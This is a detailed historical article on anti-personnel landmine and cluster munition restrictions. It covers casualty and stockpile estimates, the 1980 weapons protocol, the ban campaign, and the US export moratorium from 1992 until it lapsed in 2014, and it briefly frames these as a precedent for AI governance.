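# National landmine and cluster munition bans and the treaties that followed

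## The weapons and the law before 1992

Many states have renounced anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions by treaty. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also known as the Ottawa treaty, forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions does the same for bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosives. In both cases, individual states stopped exporting, using or holding the weapon before any treaty required them to. Willing governments then negotiated a treaty under rules that let no single state block the result. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. People who want to halt the development of advanced AI have treated this sequence as a precedent. How useful it is to them depends on what the national measures achieved and whether the treaties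 changed the behavior of states that didn't join.

At the start of the 1990s, almost every army held mines as ordinary equipment. The law regulated how soldiers placed them but left states free to make, keep and sell them.

### Anti-personnel mines

There is little evidence on how well mines work in battle. In the mid-1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, could find no public study, so it commissioned one from Patrick Blagden, a British brigadier and former UN adviser on mine clearance. The resulting study, *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), covers 26 conflicts since 1940 and explains how the mines work.

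A typical anti-personnel mine holds 10 to 250 grams of explosive and goes off under 5 to 50 kilograms of pressure, so a small child can trigger the more sensitive models. Blast mines lie on or just under the surface and explode underfoot. Fragmentation mines usually have a tripwire and throw metal over a wide area; in "jumping" models, a small charge first lifts the mine to about stomach height. An anti-vehicle mine, which soldiers usually call an anti-tank mine, holds 2 to 9 kilograms of explosive and needs 100 to 300 kilograms of pressure, more than a person on foot exerts. The Mine Ban Treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines. It also allows the Claymore, a directional charge, if a soldier fires it by remote command and no tripwire is attached. Several national laws contain the same exception.

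Armies lay minefields mainly to delay an attacker and steer him onto ground where artillery, tanks and aircraft can hit him. They scatter anti-personnel mines among the anti-vehicle ones to stop enemy soldiers from lifting the larger mines by hand. Troops must watch the minefield constantly and cover it with fire, because an undisturbed enemy can clear a path through it. In the 1970s, Rhodesia's army stopped guarding a 359-kilometre minefield along the border with Mozambique within months of laying it, and guerrillas used shovels to get through. Irregular forces also used mines for other purposes. In 1992, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia mined around villagers' fields and then "leased" the land back to them for most of the crop.

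Blagden found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome, and a group of serving and retired officers from eight countries endorsed his conclusions. However, the study's sponsor, the ICRC, was not neutral, since it had already called for a total ban in February 1994. Military historians had also recorded so little about the weapon that the lack of evidence for its value partly reflects a lack of records. Later experience supports his finding, at least for static minefields facing a well-equipped attacker. According to the ICRC's *Measured in decades* (2026), coalition forces breached the extensive minefields around Baghdad within hours in 2003, and the mines and other ordnance left there injured civilians for years afterwards.

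An ordinary mine has no mechanism to destroy or deactivate itself. Mines from the Second World War were still causing casualties in Libya half a century later, and the stable, waterproof plastics that manufacturers adopted in the 1950s and 1960s are likely to last for decades. A plastic blast mine may contain so little metal that a detector misses it. The ICRC put the price of a mine at about $3 and the cost of clearing it at $200 to $1,000. Warning signs disappear because villagers take the posts and wire for housing and livestock pens, and maps become inaccurate because mines move. South African engineers found some that had shifted 30 centimetres in the soil and others floating after heavy rain.

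### Self-destructing mines and the American case for them

From the 1960s, aircraft, guns and rockets could scatter mines across a battlefield far faster than engineers could bury them. A single fighter could drop up to 600 American Gator mines in one sortie. Nobody could map each mine or fence the area, and a commander's own troops might have to cross it the next day. American designers responded with mines that have a limited life. A timer blows the mine up after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If the timer fails, the battery that powers the fuse runs flat within about 120 days, leaving the mine inert. American officials call such mines "smart" or "non-persistent" and older, long-lived ones "dumb".

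The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, a 1998 briefing for the US Congress, sets out the argument for keeping landmines. They help a small force hold off a larger one, which mattered more as the US Army shrank after the Cold War and expected to send lightly armed troops ahead of its tanks. In army simulations and exercises, forces with advanced mines suffered fewer casualties and inflicted more, by a factor of two. The argument also holds that because these mines destroy themselves, they add nothing to the danger civilians face after a war, and arguably pose less danger during one than the concentrated gunfire that would replace them. The briefing also expresses doubt that other countries or irregular forces would give up mines because the United States had.

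Much of this depends on how reliably the mines destroy themselves, which the Pentagon put at 99.99 percent. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, compared that figure with results from the 1991 Gulf War, in which US forces reported scattering about 118,000 self-destructing mines. At the Pentagon's rate, about 12 should have failed. A contractor clearing one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported 1,977 failures, just over half of them anti-personnel mines. If both reported counts are right, at least 1.7 percent of the mines did not destroy themselves.

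The contractor's data have a flaw, because they include 746 artillery-delivered anti-vehicle mines although the Pentagon recorded firing only 432 of that type. Leaving out all 746 still gives 1,231 failures, about a hundred times the expected number. The Department of Defense objected that the auditors had overstated the failures by confusing landmines with other unexploded ordnance, but the contractor had counted the two separately and found nearly 118,000 duds of other kinds. The army's field manual, which GAO quotes, gave a failure rate of 2 to 5 percent. It is uncertain how many of these mines could still explode once their batteries were flat. Some of the contractor's staff believed they had seen Gators explode more than a year after the war.

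Some of Blagden's objections would apply even if every mine self-destructed on time. A self-destructing mine is as dangerous as any other until its timer runs out, and commanders are tempted to use more of them because they are easy to deliver. Unless reliability reaches the 99.6 percent that humanitarian deminers work to, clearance teams must also search a field that may hold a few live mines as slowly as one that holds many. There was also a diplomatic difficulty, because poorer states had noticed that a rule permitting self-destructing mines and restricting the cheap kind would favour the few countries able to make the self-destructing ones.

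### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a container that opens over the target and releases submunitions, small explosive charges meant to detonate when they hit the ground. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation* distinguishes two harms to civilians. During the attack, the submunitions fall across a whole area, on soldiers and civilians alike. Afterwards, the ones that failed to explode stay in the ground.

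GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) gives the figures for the Multiple Launch Rocket System, an American launcher that normally fires its full load of 12 rockets. Each rocket carries 644 submunitions, so one load delivers 644 × 12 = 7,728. The number left unexploded is that total multiplied by the failure rate:

| Failure rate | Unexploded submunitions per launcher load |
|---|---|
| 2 percent (best result in army acceptance tests) | about 154 |
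| 5 percent (the army's goal) | about 386 |
| 23 percent (worst result) | about 1,777 |

The worst result came from rockets that testers had chilled to −25°F, so the failure rate in the desert was probably lower. The army kept no count of failures there.

As a submunition tumbles, a ribbon on its tail has to shake an arming screw loose, and about half the duds that testers examined had failed because the screw had not loosened enough. About a fifth had failed because they struck the ground at too shallow an angle. Engineers told GAO that the designers had not considered the safety of anyone crossing the ground afterwards, because the army expected to fire the rockets at advancing Soviet forces in Europe while its own troops stayed on the defensive. In the Gulf War the troops advanced, and American submunitions killed at least 25 US service members.

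Even a low failure rate left many duds because so many submunitions were used. According to Human Rights Watch's *Persian Gulf* (2003), the US-led coalition dropped bombs containing about 20 million submunitions in 1991 and reportedly fired artillery projectiles containing more than 30 million. If every type had met the 5 percent goal, about 2.5 million would still have failed. Human Rights Watch likens each dud to an anti-personnel mine. Blagden thought unexploded munitions were generally less dangerous than mines because most lie on the surface and they are not designed to explode when touched, a design difference that also mattered in law.

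### The general rules and the 1980 protocol

Two general rules of the law of war applied to both weapons. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, which rules out attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. They also may not use weapons whose damage is out of proportion to their military purpose, a principle that goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Both rules are customary law, so they bind every state, whatever treaties it has joined. *Crimes of War*, a reference work, records that some lawyers argue these rules already make mines unlawful, because a mine explodes whether a farmer or a soldier steps on it. Governments did not accept this argument. Michael Schmitt's *Déjà Vu* (Lieber Institute, 2022) notes that even the ICRC has not asserted that customary law forbids anti-personnel mines as such.

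The specific rules came in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in Geneva on 10 October 1980. The CCW is a framework. Its main text contains general provisions, and separate protocols deal with particular weapons. Protocol II, formally the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1980) and other devices, outlawed some booby-traps but no type of mine. It restricted use as follows:

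- Nobody may direct mines at civilians or lay them indiscriminately. Indiscriminate use includes any placement likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive next to the expected military advantage.
- In towns and villages where ground combat is neither under way nor imminent, forces may lay mines by hand only close to an enemy military objective, or with protection for civilians such as signs, sentries, warnings or fences.
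- Forces may scatter mines from a distance only within an area that is or contains a military objective, and only if they can record the location accurately or each mine has a mechanism to neutralise it.
- The parties must record "pre-planned" minefields. For all others they must "endeavour" to do so.

Many of Protocol II's rules were qualified. Forces had to warn civilians of scattered mines "unless circumstances do not permit", and the precautions they owed civilians were those "practicable or practically possible" at the time. After a war, the parties only had to try to agree on who would clear the mines. The protocol provided for no inspections, complaints procedure or penalties for breaches. It did not limit production, stockpiles or exports, and it permitted mines that no detector could find. Most importantly, it did not apply to civil wars, where most mines were laid; states extended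 the mine rules to internal conflicts only in an amended version of 1996. Protocol II did not cover cluster munitions, because it defines a mine as something "designed" to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle, and a dud submunition does so by accident.

By the end of 1995 only 57 states had joined the CCW, compared with 186 for the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The ICRC judged that the treaty had little or no effect on the use of anti-personnel mines, even in regions whose states were members. Blagden's survey suggests that wider membership alone would not have helped much. He found few cases of forces following the law or their own doctrine. The clearest exception was the wars between India and Pakistan, where disciplined troops mapped their minefields, exchanged the maps and soon cleared the ground. Those wars were short and fairly static, and most of the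 mines lay in farmland that both countries wanted back.

### Consensus, signature and ratification

Any tightening of these rules had to pass through a forum that works by consensus, where a single state can block a proposal. The CCW's text does not prescribe consensus. Under Article 8, states adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which delegates adopted without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a policy brief from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, reports that the UN's legal office advised in 1995 that this failure to agree had created no binding rule and that the conference was free to choose another procedure. States have kept the practice anyway. In *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* (2022), the disarmament campaigner Ray Acheson complains that Russia alone had just overridden the priorities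 of the vast majority of members.

The Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva that produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, also decides by consensus. One reason for requiring consensus is that a treaty every major military power accepts will bind the states with the largest arsenals. The US government later preferred the Conference for talks on mines because it hoped for wider participation there. But consensus also allows the least willing state to limit how far a treaty goes or to block it entirely.

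States that agree on a treaty's text are not yet bound by it. A state first signs, signalling that it intends to join and taking on an obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies, usually after a vote in parliament, to consent to be bound. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified, and for states that ratify later, it takes effect some months after they do so. These steps can be years apart. The CCW entered into force in December 1983. Ireland had signed in April 1981 but did not ratify until March 1995, according to the treaty record reproduced in the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2007), and the convention bound it from that September. The United States signed in 1982, and its Senate approved ratification thirteen years later.

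### What a state can do alone

A government can restrict landmines without waiting for a treaty, and some measures require it to give up much more than others. An export moratorium suspends sales and transfers abroad, usually for a fixed, renewable period. The state's own army can still keep and lay mines, and its factories can still supply the army. The United States adopted an export moratorium in 1992, initially for one year, when the CCW placed no limits on transfers.

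A use moratorium restricts the state's own soldiers, so defence ministries resist it harder. It can still have wide exceptions. The moratorium that the US Congress passed in 1996 was to last one year, starting three years after enactment, and exempted international borders, demilitarised zones and command-detonated Claymore mines.

A comprehensive national ban forbids use, production, stockpiling and transfer. Belgium passed the first such law on anti-personnel mines in 1995 and the first on cluster munitions in 2006. A ban in statute lasts until parliament repeals it, without the renewals that a moratorium needs. Measures based only on executive policy are even easier to undo, and Schmitt counts a change of course on mines under every American administration since Bill Clinton's. None of these measures creates a duty towards other countries, but a state that joins a treaty takes on such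 a duty and can end it only by withdrawing as the treaty and international law allow.

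## Mine casualty figures and the campaign for a ban, 1991–1997

The first of these national measures, the American export moratorium, came in 1992. A few years earlier, nobody had been counting the people injured by mines. Chris Horwood, who worked in Cambodia for the British clearance charity Mines Advisory Group, writes in *Humanitarian Mine Action* (2000) that aid agencies noticed the problem between 1989 and 1993, after Soviet troops left Afghanistan, Vietnamese troops left Cambodia and Kurds fled Iraqi government forces. No UN department was responsible for mines, and most charities regarded them as a military matter.

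The first data came from hospitals. In 1991, Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver of the ICRC described the wounds of 754 mine victims treated at two of its hospitals. They grouped the victims into those who had stepped on a blast mine, those hit by fragments at a distance, and those who had been handling the mine. A later medical paper, *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, calls their description an important basis of the campaign for a ban.

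Also in 1991, Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, an American group of doctors, sent a team to Cambodia for six weeks. James Cobey, an orthopaedic surgeon and epidemiologist on the team, explains his method in Physicians for Human Rights' *Our Work Isn't Finished Yet*. He reviewed about two years of surgical logbooks, then scaled up the results using estimates of the country's population and its number of hospitals. He concluded that one in 236 Cambodians had stepped on a mine and reached a hospital. The figure depended on a guess about the hospitals he had not visited, and it left out everyone who died on the way to a hospital.

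The two organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) with four others in October 1992. USINFO (2003), a US government information service, lists the four as Handicap International, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Jody Williams, an American activist, coordinated the campaign, which had about 750 member organisations by early 1997. Cobey lectured to medical groups, and the American Medical Association and dozens of other health associations came to support a ban.

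Human Rights Watch's *A Deadly Legacy* (1993), written with Physicians for Human Rights, made the campaign's case at length. It combined field research from seven affected countries with US government documents on the mine trade, obtained through freedom of information requests. It also drew on *Hidden Killers*, a survey of the world's uncleared mines that the US State Department had published that year. The second edition of the survey went to Congress in January 1994. Campaigners and officials were therefore working partly from the same data when two figures, 26,000 casualties a year and 100 million or more mines in the ground, came to dominate the debate.

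### The estimate of 26,000 casualties a year

The figure of 26,000 casualties a year came from a weekly rate. Stork (1995) reports in *Hidden Death* that the State Department estimated in January 1995 that mines killed or maimed about 500 people a week. The ICRC estimated 2,000 a month, or 24,000 a year. In *Antipersonnel landmines* (1997), Chris Giannou, the medical coordinator of the ICRC's campaign against mines, explains that ICRC staff took statistics from hospitals and limb-fitting workshops in several countries, added internal reports and extrapolated from published epidemiological studies. Giannou thought the result conservative but wrote that nobody knew the true total. Horwood considered the underlying data weak.

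The two estimates may not have been independent, so their closeness is not strong evidence for either. *Landmine-Related Injuries, 1993-1996*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gave a monthly toll of 800 dead and 1,200 injured and cited both "Hidden Killers" and an ICRC overview for those numbers.

People also quoted the estimates carelessly. On 18 March 1996 the Congressional Record (1996) printed a speech by Senator Patrick Leahy, the main sponsor of American restrictions on mines, together with two newspaper articles. Those few pages contain the following rates, here converted to yearly totals:

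| Rate as stated | Casualties a year | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| One every 22 minutes | about 23,900 | State Department, in the speech |
| 600 a month | 7,200 | State Department, in the *New York Times* |
| Twice that | 14,400 | American Red Cross, in the *New York Times* |
| 26,000 a year | 26,000 | State Department, in the Associated Press report |

The *New York Times* article also gave a total of more than 20,000 a year, without noting that this was nearly three times the State Department rate it quoted further down.

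### What household surveys found

Hospital records omit people who die at the scene or never seek treatment. Two household surveys published in medical journals in 1995 were designed to include them.

In March 1994, a team from Physicians for Human Rights surveyed two areas of Mozambique: Manica province and Metuchira, a sub-district of Sofala province. *Deaths and injuries caused by landmines in Mozambique* (Ascherio, Biellik and colleagues, 1995) reported 8.1 casualties for every 1,000 living people in Manica and 16.7 in Metuchira. These rates were several times higher than those based on hospital data. Forty-eight percent of the victims had died, which helps to explain the gap. About two thirds of the victims were civilians, and anti-personnel mines had caused 81 percent of the injuries. The survey covered only two areas, and its sponsor was already campaigning for a ban, but the gap is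 too large to dismiss for those reasons.

*Social cost of land mines in four countries* (Andersson, Palha da Sousa and Paredes, 1995) reported a second, much larger survey, covering 174,489 people in 32,904 households. Between May 1994 and March 1995, interviewers collected data in 206 communities in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique, visiting neighbouring homes until they reached the number assigned to each site. Six percent of households reported a victim. The 2,100 victims amount to 12 per 1,000 people, a figure between the two Mozambican rates. A third had died in the blast, and about one in ten was a child.

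The survey also measured economic harm, which varied greatly by country. Without mines, the Cambodian households could have farmed 135 percent more land, compared with 3.6 percent more in Mozambique. In Cambodia, 61 percent of victims had gone into debt to pay for treatment. Households in which someone had tried to remove a mine were about four times as likely to have a victim, usually someone other than the person who had touched it.

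Andersson and colleagues concluded that casualties were rising, because respondents in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Mozambique reported 195 for 1980–1983 and 610 for 1990–1993. Some of that increase could be because people forgot older accidents and because families that had broken up or fled could not report theirs. Fighting also limited where the interviewers could go. In Afghanistan they worked only in easily accessible provinces, and the researchers warned against treating any of the samples as a complete national picture. In Bosnia, more than half of the incidents happened during military activity, mostly patrols. This agrees with Giannou's observation that most victims are soldiers during a war and civilians after it.

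Neither survey produced a world total, but both suggest that estimates based on hospital records were more likely to be too low than too high. There was also a bias toward overcounting. Mike Croll, a former British army engineer who had managed mine clearance for the UN in Mozambique, told the *Independent* that only about a third of the amputees there had lost their limbs to mines. He suspected that some of the others blamed a mine in order to get treatment.

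### What later counts showed

From 1999 the ICBL published a yearly report, Landmine Monitor, which counted reported casualties. Landmine Monitor's *Landmine-UXO Casualties and Survivor Assistance* (2004) recorded 8,065 for 2003, and Landmine Monitor (2006) recorded 7,328 for 2005. Both editions estimated the real number at 15,000 to 20,000 a year, because many accidents in remote areas go unreported. Landmine Monitor's *Casualties and Data Collection* (2009) gave a recorded total of 73,576 for ten years. These counts include casualties from other unexploded munitions, so the number for mines alone is lower.

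The later counts are compatible with the estimates of the mid-1990s, because casualties had probably fallen in the meantime. In September 1998, American officials said that Afghanistan and Cambodia had cut their casualty rates by two thirds. Yet that same month Inderfurth, the US special representative for demining, still used the figure of 26,000 a year. An annual toll in the low tens of thousands is plausible for the years when governments were deciding whether to ban mines, but the evidence is too thin to choose between 26,000 and, say, 15,000.

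### The estimate of 100 million mines

Estimates of the number of mines in the ground had a weaker basis. The UN estimated that recent conflicts had left more than 100 million mines in 62 countries, a figure repeated in The Spokesman-Review's *A Crippling Crisis*. *Developing Technology for Humanitarian Landmine Clearing Operations* (Moteff, 1997) gives the State Department's range as 85 to 108 million. Journalists often wrote 110 million, and the CDC wrote 120 million.

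Croll explained where part of the total came from in an interview with Serena Mackesy, *Wrong turning in a minefield* (1998). When the HALO Trust, a British clearance charity, started work in Afghanistan, the UN put the number of mines there at 35 million. A HALO engineer pointed out that Soviet forces would have had to lay more than 10,000 a day throughout their nine-year occupation. The parties then haggled the number down to 10 million. Croll said that officials later estimated totals for other countries by comparison with Afghanistan, arriving at 7 million for Cambodia and 2 to 3 million for Mozambique. He believed Mozambique had at most 200,000 and told visiting journalists so, but they kept printing the official number.

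This is one man's recollection, from an interview about his new book, but other countries' figures were wrong on a similar scale. According to Landmine Monitor's *Humanitarian Mine Action* (1999), the estimate for Kuwait after the Gulf War was 7 million mines, but the total after clearance was 1.7 million. It also reports that the estimate for Egypt fell from 23 million to about 2 million after a survey found that someone had apparently classed every kind of munition there as a mine.

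In 1998 the State Department cut its estimate of landmines worldwide to between 60 and 70 million. Its analysts re-estimated the number of mines in twelve heavily affected countries, calculated how far the new figures fell below the UN's, and applied the difference to the world total. Porth (1998) reported in *Lower, "Realistic" Estimate of Embedded Landmines Is Published* that the official presenting the new edition called the earlier numbers "best guesses" based on little practical experience. But the new total was also extrapolated, from twelve countries that did not include Kuwait or Egypt, so even 60 million may have been too high.

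Giannou called the claim of over 100 million mines a fiction and thought the true number mattered little. A square kilometre of Angolan farmland is useless to farmers whether it holds ten mines or ten million. In 1996, deminers found four mines in three months of work in a Mozambican village whose roughly 10,000 inhabitants had all left for fear of mines.

### Princess Diana and the idea of a focusing event

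Mines injure people a few at a time, mostly in places reporters seldom visit. Governments can neglect such problems for years. Political scientists use the term "focusing event", associated with John Kingdon, for a sudden disaster or crisis that pushes a neglected problem onto the political agenda. Showing that an event had this effect requires evidence that attention rose afterwards and that officials then did something they would otherwise have done later or not at all.

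Diana, Princess of Wales, is the public figure most often associated with the campaign against mines. In January 1997 she walked through a minefield in Huambo, Angola. The HALO Trust's *20 years after Diana's visit, landmines are still killing Angola's children* (2017) used an image of the walk. She visited mine victims in Bosnia in August 1997 and died in Paris on the 31st, the day before governments met in Oslo to negotiate the treaty.

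Many of the important decisions came before Princess Diana's first visit, to Angola. Belgium passed its ban in 1995. Twenty-four states were calling for an international ban by March 1996, and in October of that year Canada announced that it would try to conclude a treaty in Ottawa. Others came between the Angola visit and her death. South Africa banned the use of anti-personnel mines on 20 February 1997, Britain's new Labour government renounced them in May, and the United States agreed in August to take part in the Oslo talks. Delegates adopted the treaty text in September, and 122 states signed it in December.

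The order of events is consistent with Diana having had some influence, but it is poor evidence that she did. South Africa acted five weeks after her visit, but also days before the campaign's international conference in neighbouring Mozambique, which explains the timing at least as well. Her influence was probably greatest in Britain, but the change of government there is a simpler explanation. The Oslo conference may have received more press coverage after her death, which could have made delegates reluctant to weaken the text, but they had come to negotiate a ban anyway.

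Croll told Mackesy that Diana had benefited more from the mines issue than the issue had from her, although he accepted that she had made it better known. He also said she got involved only four months before the treaty was signed. That is true of her Bosnia visit, but she had visited Angola almost eleven months before the signing.

There is better evidence that an earlier event, the deployment of American troops to Bosnia, drew attention to mines. The troops began arriving in December 1995, and by mid-March mines had caused 42 casualties among the NATO forces there, seven of them fatal. The Congressional Research Service credits the deployment with focusing the attention of Congress, journalists and the public on mines. In March 1996 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Shalikashvili, ordered a review of the military's opposition to a ban. Pentagon officials attributed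 the review partly to pressure from Congress and the international campaign, and the *New York Times* reported that both had gained momentum from the deployment. But the Senate had voted for a moratorium on mine use in August 1995, before the troops arrived, and the United States never joined the treaty. Kingdon thought that a focusing event seldom puts a subject on the agenda unless people are already concerned about it.

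In October 1997, the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced that the ICBL and Jody Williams would share the Nobel Peace Prize. The Oslo conference had ended a few weeks earlier, so the prize came too late to affect the text of the treaty. The announcement could still have encouraged governments to sign in December, a week before the award ceremony.

### Whether the figures misdirected policy

Some of the campaign's harshest critics worked in mine clearance. In March 1997, two months after Diana's walk through the minefield, HALO's director, Guy Willoughby, called the campaign "totally irrelevant". Grainger (1997) reported his reasons in *Anti-mine bid a 'waste of money', says Halo*. Willoughby said that armies lay most minefields for defence and would not stop when they were in danger of losing. He said the mines killing Cambodians were already in the ground, and he thought the money spent on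 conferences was wasted. Croll gave the example of the Soros Foundation, which had given the campaign $3 million, enough to pay for a 200-man clearance operation for a year. He also said that neither governments nor private donors had increased their funding for clearance.

American spending is evidence against his last point. It rose from $10 million for programmes in five countries in 1993 to $92 million in 21 countries in 1998, although some of this paid for military training rather than clearance. Governments and other donors also pledged about $500 million when the treaty opened for signature, but Landmine Monitor could not establish how much reached the minefields. The campaign may well have attracted more money for clearance than it used.

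Inflated estimates of the number of mines probably did some harm to clearance policy. Dividing a huge total by a small annual clearance rate made the task look hopeless. Andersson and colleagues quoted a World Health Organization estimate that clearance would take 1,100 years, the result of dividing 110 million mines by 100,000 a year. Croll objected that about 110 million mines lay in Europe and North Africa in 1945 and that 85 percent of them were gone by 1947. When the State Department lowered its estimate, its officials said governments and charities were now more willing to pay for clearance because the problem looked solvable. Counting mines also distracted planners from more useful measures, such as how much land people could not use and how many people lived nearby.

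A ban stops new mines from being laid but does not remove old ones, so the case for it did not depend on that total. The rate of laying was more relevant, but it was also doubtful. In the mid-1990s the UN and the US government estimated that armies and rebels planted 2.5 million mines a year while deminers removed 80,000. Stork's figures for 1994 were 2 million planted and 800,000 cleared, which is ten times the UN and US figure for clearance. By 1998 the State Department believed that more mines were being removed than laid. Landmine Monitor gave most of the credit to the movement for a ban, but some of the apparent fall in laying may have been a correction of an earlier overestimate.

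The campaign replied to Willoughby that clearance without a ban would never end. Tim Carstairs of the UK Working Group on Landmines compared HALO to a charity that makes artificial legs for polio victims while opposing vaccination. This argument required only that mines were hurting many thousands of people a year, which the surveys support. Willoughby also doubted that armies would obey a ban, and early experience was mixed. Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal apparently used mines in 1998 after signing the treaty, but Landmine Monitor found no country where anyone was still laying them on a very large and sustained scale.

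## The United States export moratorium from 1992

The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1992, the month the ICBL formed. Two Democrats in Congress, Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont and Representative Lane Evans of Illinois, a former Marine, initiated the one-year moratorium and got it into the defence authorization act, the yearly law that sets policy for the armed forces. President George H. W. Bush signed the act on 23 October as Public Law 102-484, with the moratorium in section 1365.

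### What section 1365 forbade

For one year, the government could not sell anti-personnel mines, finance their sale, transfer them, license their export or supply them as foreign aid. CustomsMobile reproduces the law's full text from the US Code. The law's definition made no exception for self-destructing mines, and it also covered booby traps and hand-placed devices that a soldier fires by remote control. On a plain reading, that includes the command-detonated Claymore, which the later Mine Ban Treaty does not ban. Anti-vehicle mines could still be exported.

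The section also made it US policy to seek "verifiable international agreements" that would prohibit the trade in anti-personnel mines but only further limit their use, production, possession and deployment. In the section's opening findings, Congress explained that it was acting first because a moratorium would set an example for other countries in negotiations on these agreements.

The State Department put the law into effect with a notice in the Federal Register on 18 November. Human Rights Watch's *Export and Transfer of Landmines* quotes the notice as suspending all licences, sales and transfers of the mines "until further notice". The dates show that Congress acted first, although a later chronology from USINFO has the government banning exports and Congress formalising the ban afterwards.

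The Mine Ban Treaty expressly allows transfers for training and research in mine clearance, but section 1365 had no such exception. Small transfers of that kind went on anyway. The United States gave Canada 140 mines in 2001 to test protective equipment for deminers. In the 2004 fiscal year it sold Germany 32 canisters that each held five anti-vehicle mines and one anti-personnel mine. Officials seem to have read an exception into the law, though few supporters of a ban would object to testing deminers' equipment. Human Rights Watch asked the government for years how it justified the transfers and got no answer.

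### The trade that it stopped

The United States exported more than 5.6 million anti-personnel mines to 38 countries between 1969 and 1992, according to Human Rights Watch. The organisation based its count on government records of arms sales and military aid, which it obtained in 1994 through a freedom of information request. About 4.14 million of the mines had no self-destruct mechanism, some 80,000 did, and 1.36 million were Claymores. The total does not include any direct sales by companies.

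Human Rights Watch's earlier report, *Exposing the Source* (1997), gave 4.4 million for the same years. Without Claymores, the later count falls to about 4.2 million, so most of the gap between the two totals probably comes from whether Claymores count as mines. The Pentagon had by then started to call them "command-detonated munitions".

Clearance teams have found American-made mines in at least 29 affected countries. Only 16 of the 38 recipients count as affected, so many of the mines must have arrived by other routes, such as resale, capture or use by American forces. Richard Kidd, who ran the State Department's mine clearance office, wrote in 2005 that nearly all the mines being cleared worldwide were made outside the United States. The number of countries with American mines cannot disprove his claim, because it does not show how many mines were found in each.

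Stockpiles give a better idea of quantity. Twenty-one states that had given up landmines declared 2.9 million mines from the United States, compared with 1.4 million from China and 1.06 million from Russia and the Soviet Union. This comparison probably exaggerates the American share of world trade, because many American allies had joined the treaty and declared their stocks, while many buyers of Soviet and Chinese mines had not.

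By 1992 very little of this trade was left. According to the findings in section 1365, the State Department had approved ten commercial export licences in ten years, worth $980,000 together, and the Pentagon had approved the sale of 13,156 mines in five years for $841,145. The U.S. Senate's *Landmine Moratorium Extension Act of 1993* (1993), Leahy's bill to prolong the moratorium, gives a ten-year figure for government sales of 109,129 mines. These numbers translate into the following yearly averages:

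| Period | Mines exported | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1992, sales and military aid | 5.6 million | about 233,000 |
| Ten years to 1993, government sales | 109,129 | about 10,900 |
| Five years to 1992, government sales | 13,156 | about 2,600 |

Only the first row includes mines given away as aid, so the real decline may have been less steep. Even so, exports had almost disappeared by the time Congress imposed the moratorium in 1992, and its finding that the United States was "not a major exporter" was fair.

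### Seven laws and an expiry date

In 1993, Leahy introduced a bill to extend the moratorium for the first time. The Senate leaders of both parties, George Mitchell and Bob Dole, co-sponsored it, and Evans introduced a companion bill in the House. The sponsors wanted three more years so that the moratorium would outlast a UN conference to review the CCW, which they expected in late 1994 or early 1995. When Leahy offered the extension as an amendment, all 100 senators voted for it, as ProPublica's *Senate Vote 258* records. The president signed it five weeks after the moratorium's first year had ended, but Congress counted the new period from October 1992, so there was no formal gap.

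Congress then extended the period five more times:

| Law | Date | Added | Total | Ran until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Law 102-484, section 1365 | 23 October 1992 | 1 year | 1 year | October 1993 |
| Public Law 103-160, section 1423 | 30 November 1993 | 3 years | 4 years | October 1996 |
| Public Law 104-107, section 558 | 12 February 1996 | 1 year | 5 years | October 1997 |
| Public Law 104-208, section 556 | 30 September 1996 | 3 years | 8 years | October 2000 |
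| Public Law 106-113, section 553 | 29 November 1999 | 3 years | 11 years | October 2003 |
| Public Law 107-115, section 548 | 10 January 2002 | 5 years | 16 years | October 2008 |
| Public Law 110-161, section 634(j) | 26 December 2007 | 6 years | 22 years | October 2014 |

The last five renewals were single clauses in large spending acts, and drafting errors suggest that they received little scrutiny. In 1999 Congress ordered "five-year" changed to "11-year", although an earlier law had already replaced "five-year" with "eight-year". In 2007 it specified the wrong place in the sentence for the new wording. Both times the editors of the US Code made the change Congress had evidently meant.

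The statutory ban on exports lapsed in October 2014, though Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*, an entry on the United States written in 2018, can give the impression that it is still law. The entry says that US law has prohibited exports since 1992 through a moratorium that Congress had "extended multiple times", but a footnote dates the end of the last extension to 2014. The notes in the US Code support the footnote. They list changes to the surrounding arms export law up to December 2025, but the moratorium was last changed in 2007, and the prohibition still applies only "during the 22 year period beginning on October 23, 1992". The statement of policy had no time limit and remains in the statute. Congress could have put a new export ban in an unrelated act, where a reader of section 1365 would miss it, but Landmine Monitor mentions none.

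After that date, the main restraint was executive policy. The Clinton administration had announced a "permanent ban" on exports in January 1997, but in 2005 Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the Bush administration still accepted it. In September 2014, a month before the statute lapsed, the Obama administration pledged not to help other countries use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines outside Korea. The State Department's 1992 notice may also have remained in force, because it had no fixed end date. The amended mine protocol to the CCW, which the United States ratified in 1999, also limits transfers but permits trade in mines that meet its standards.

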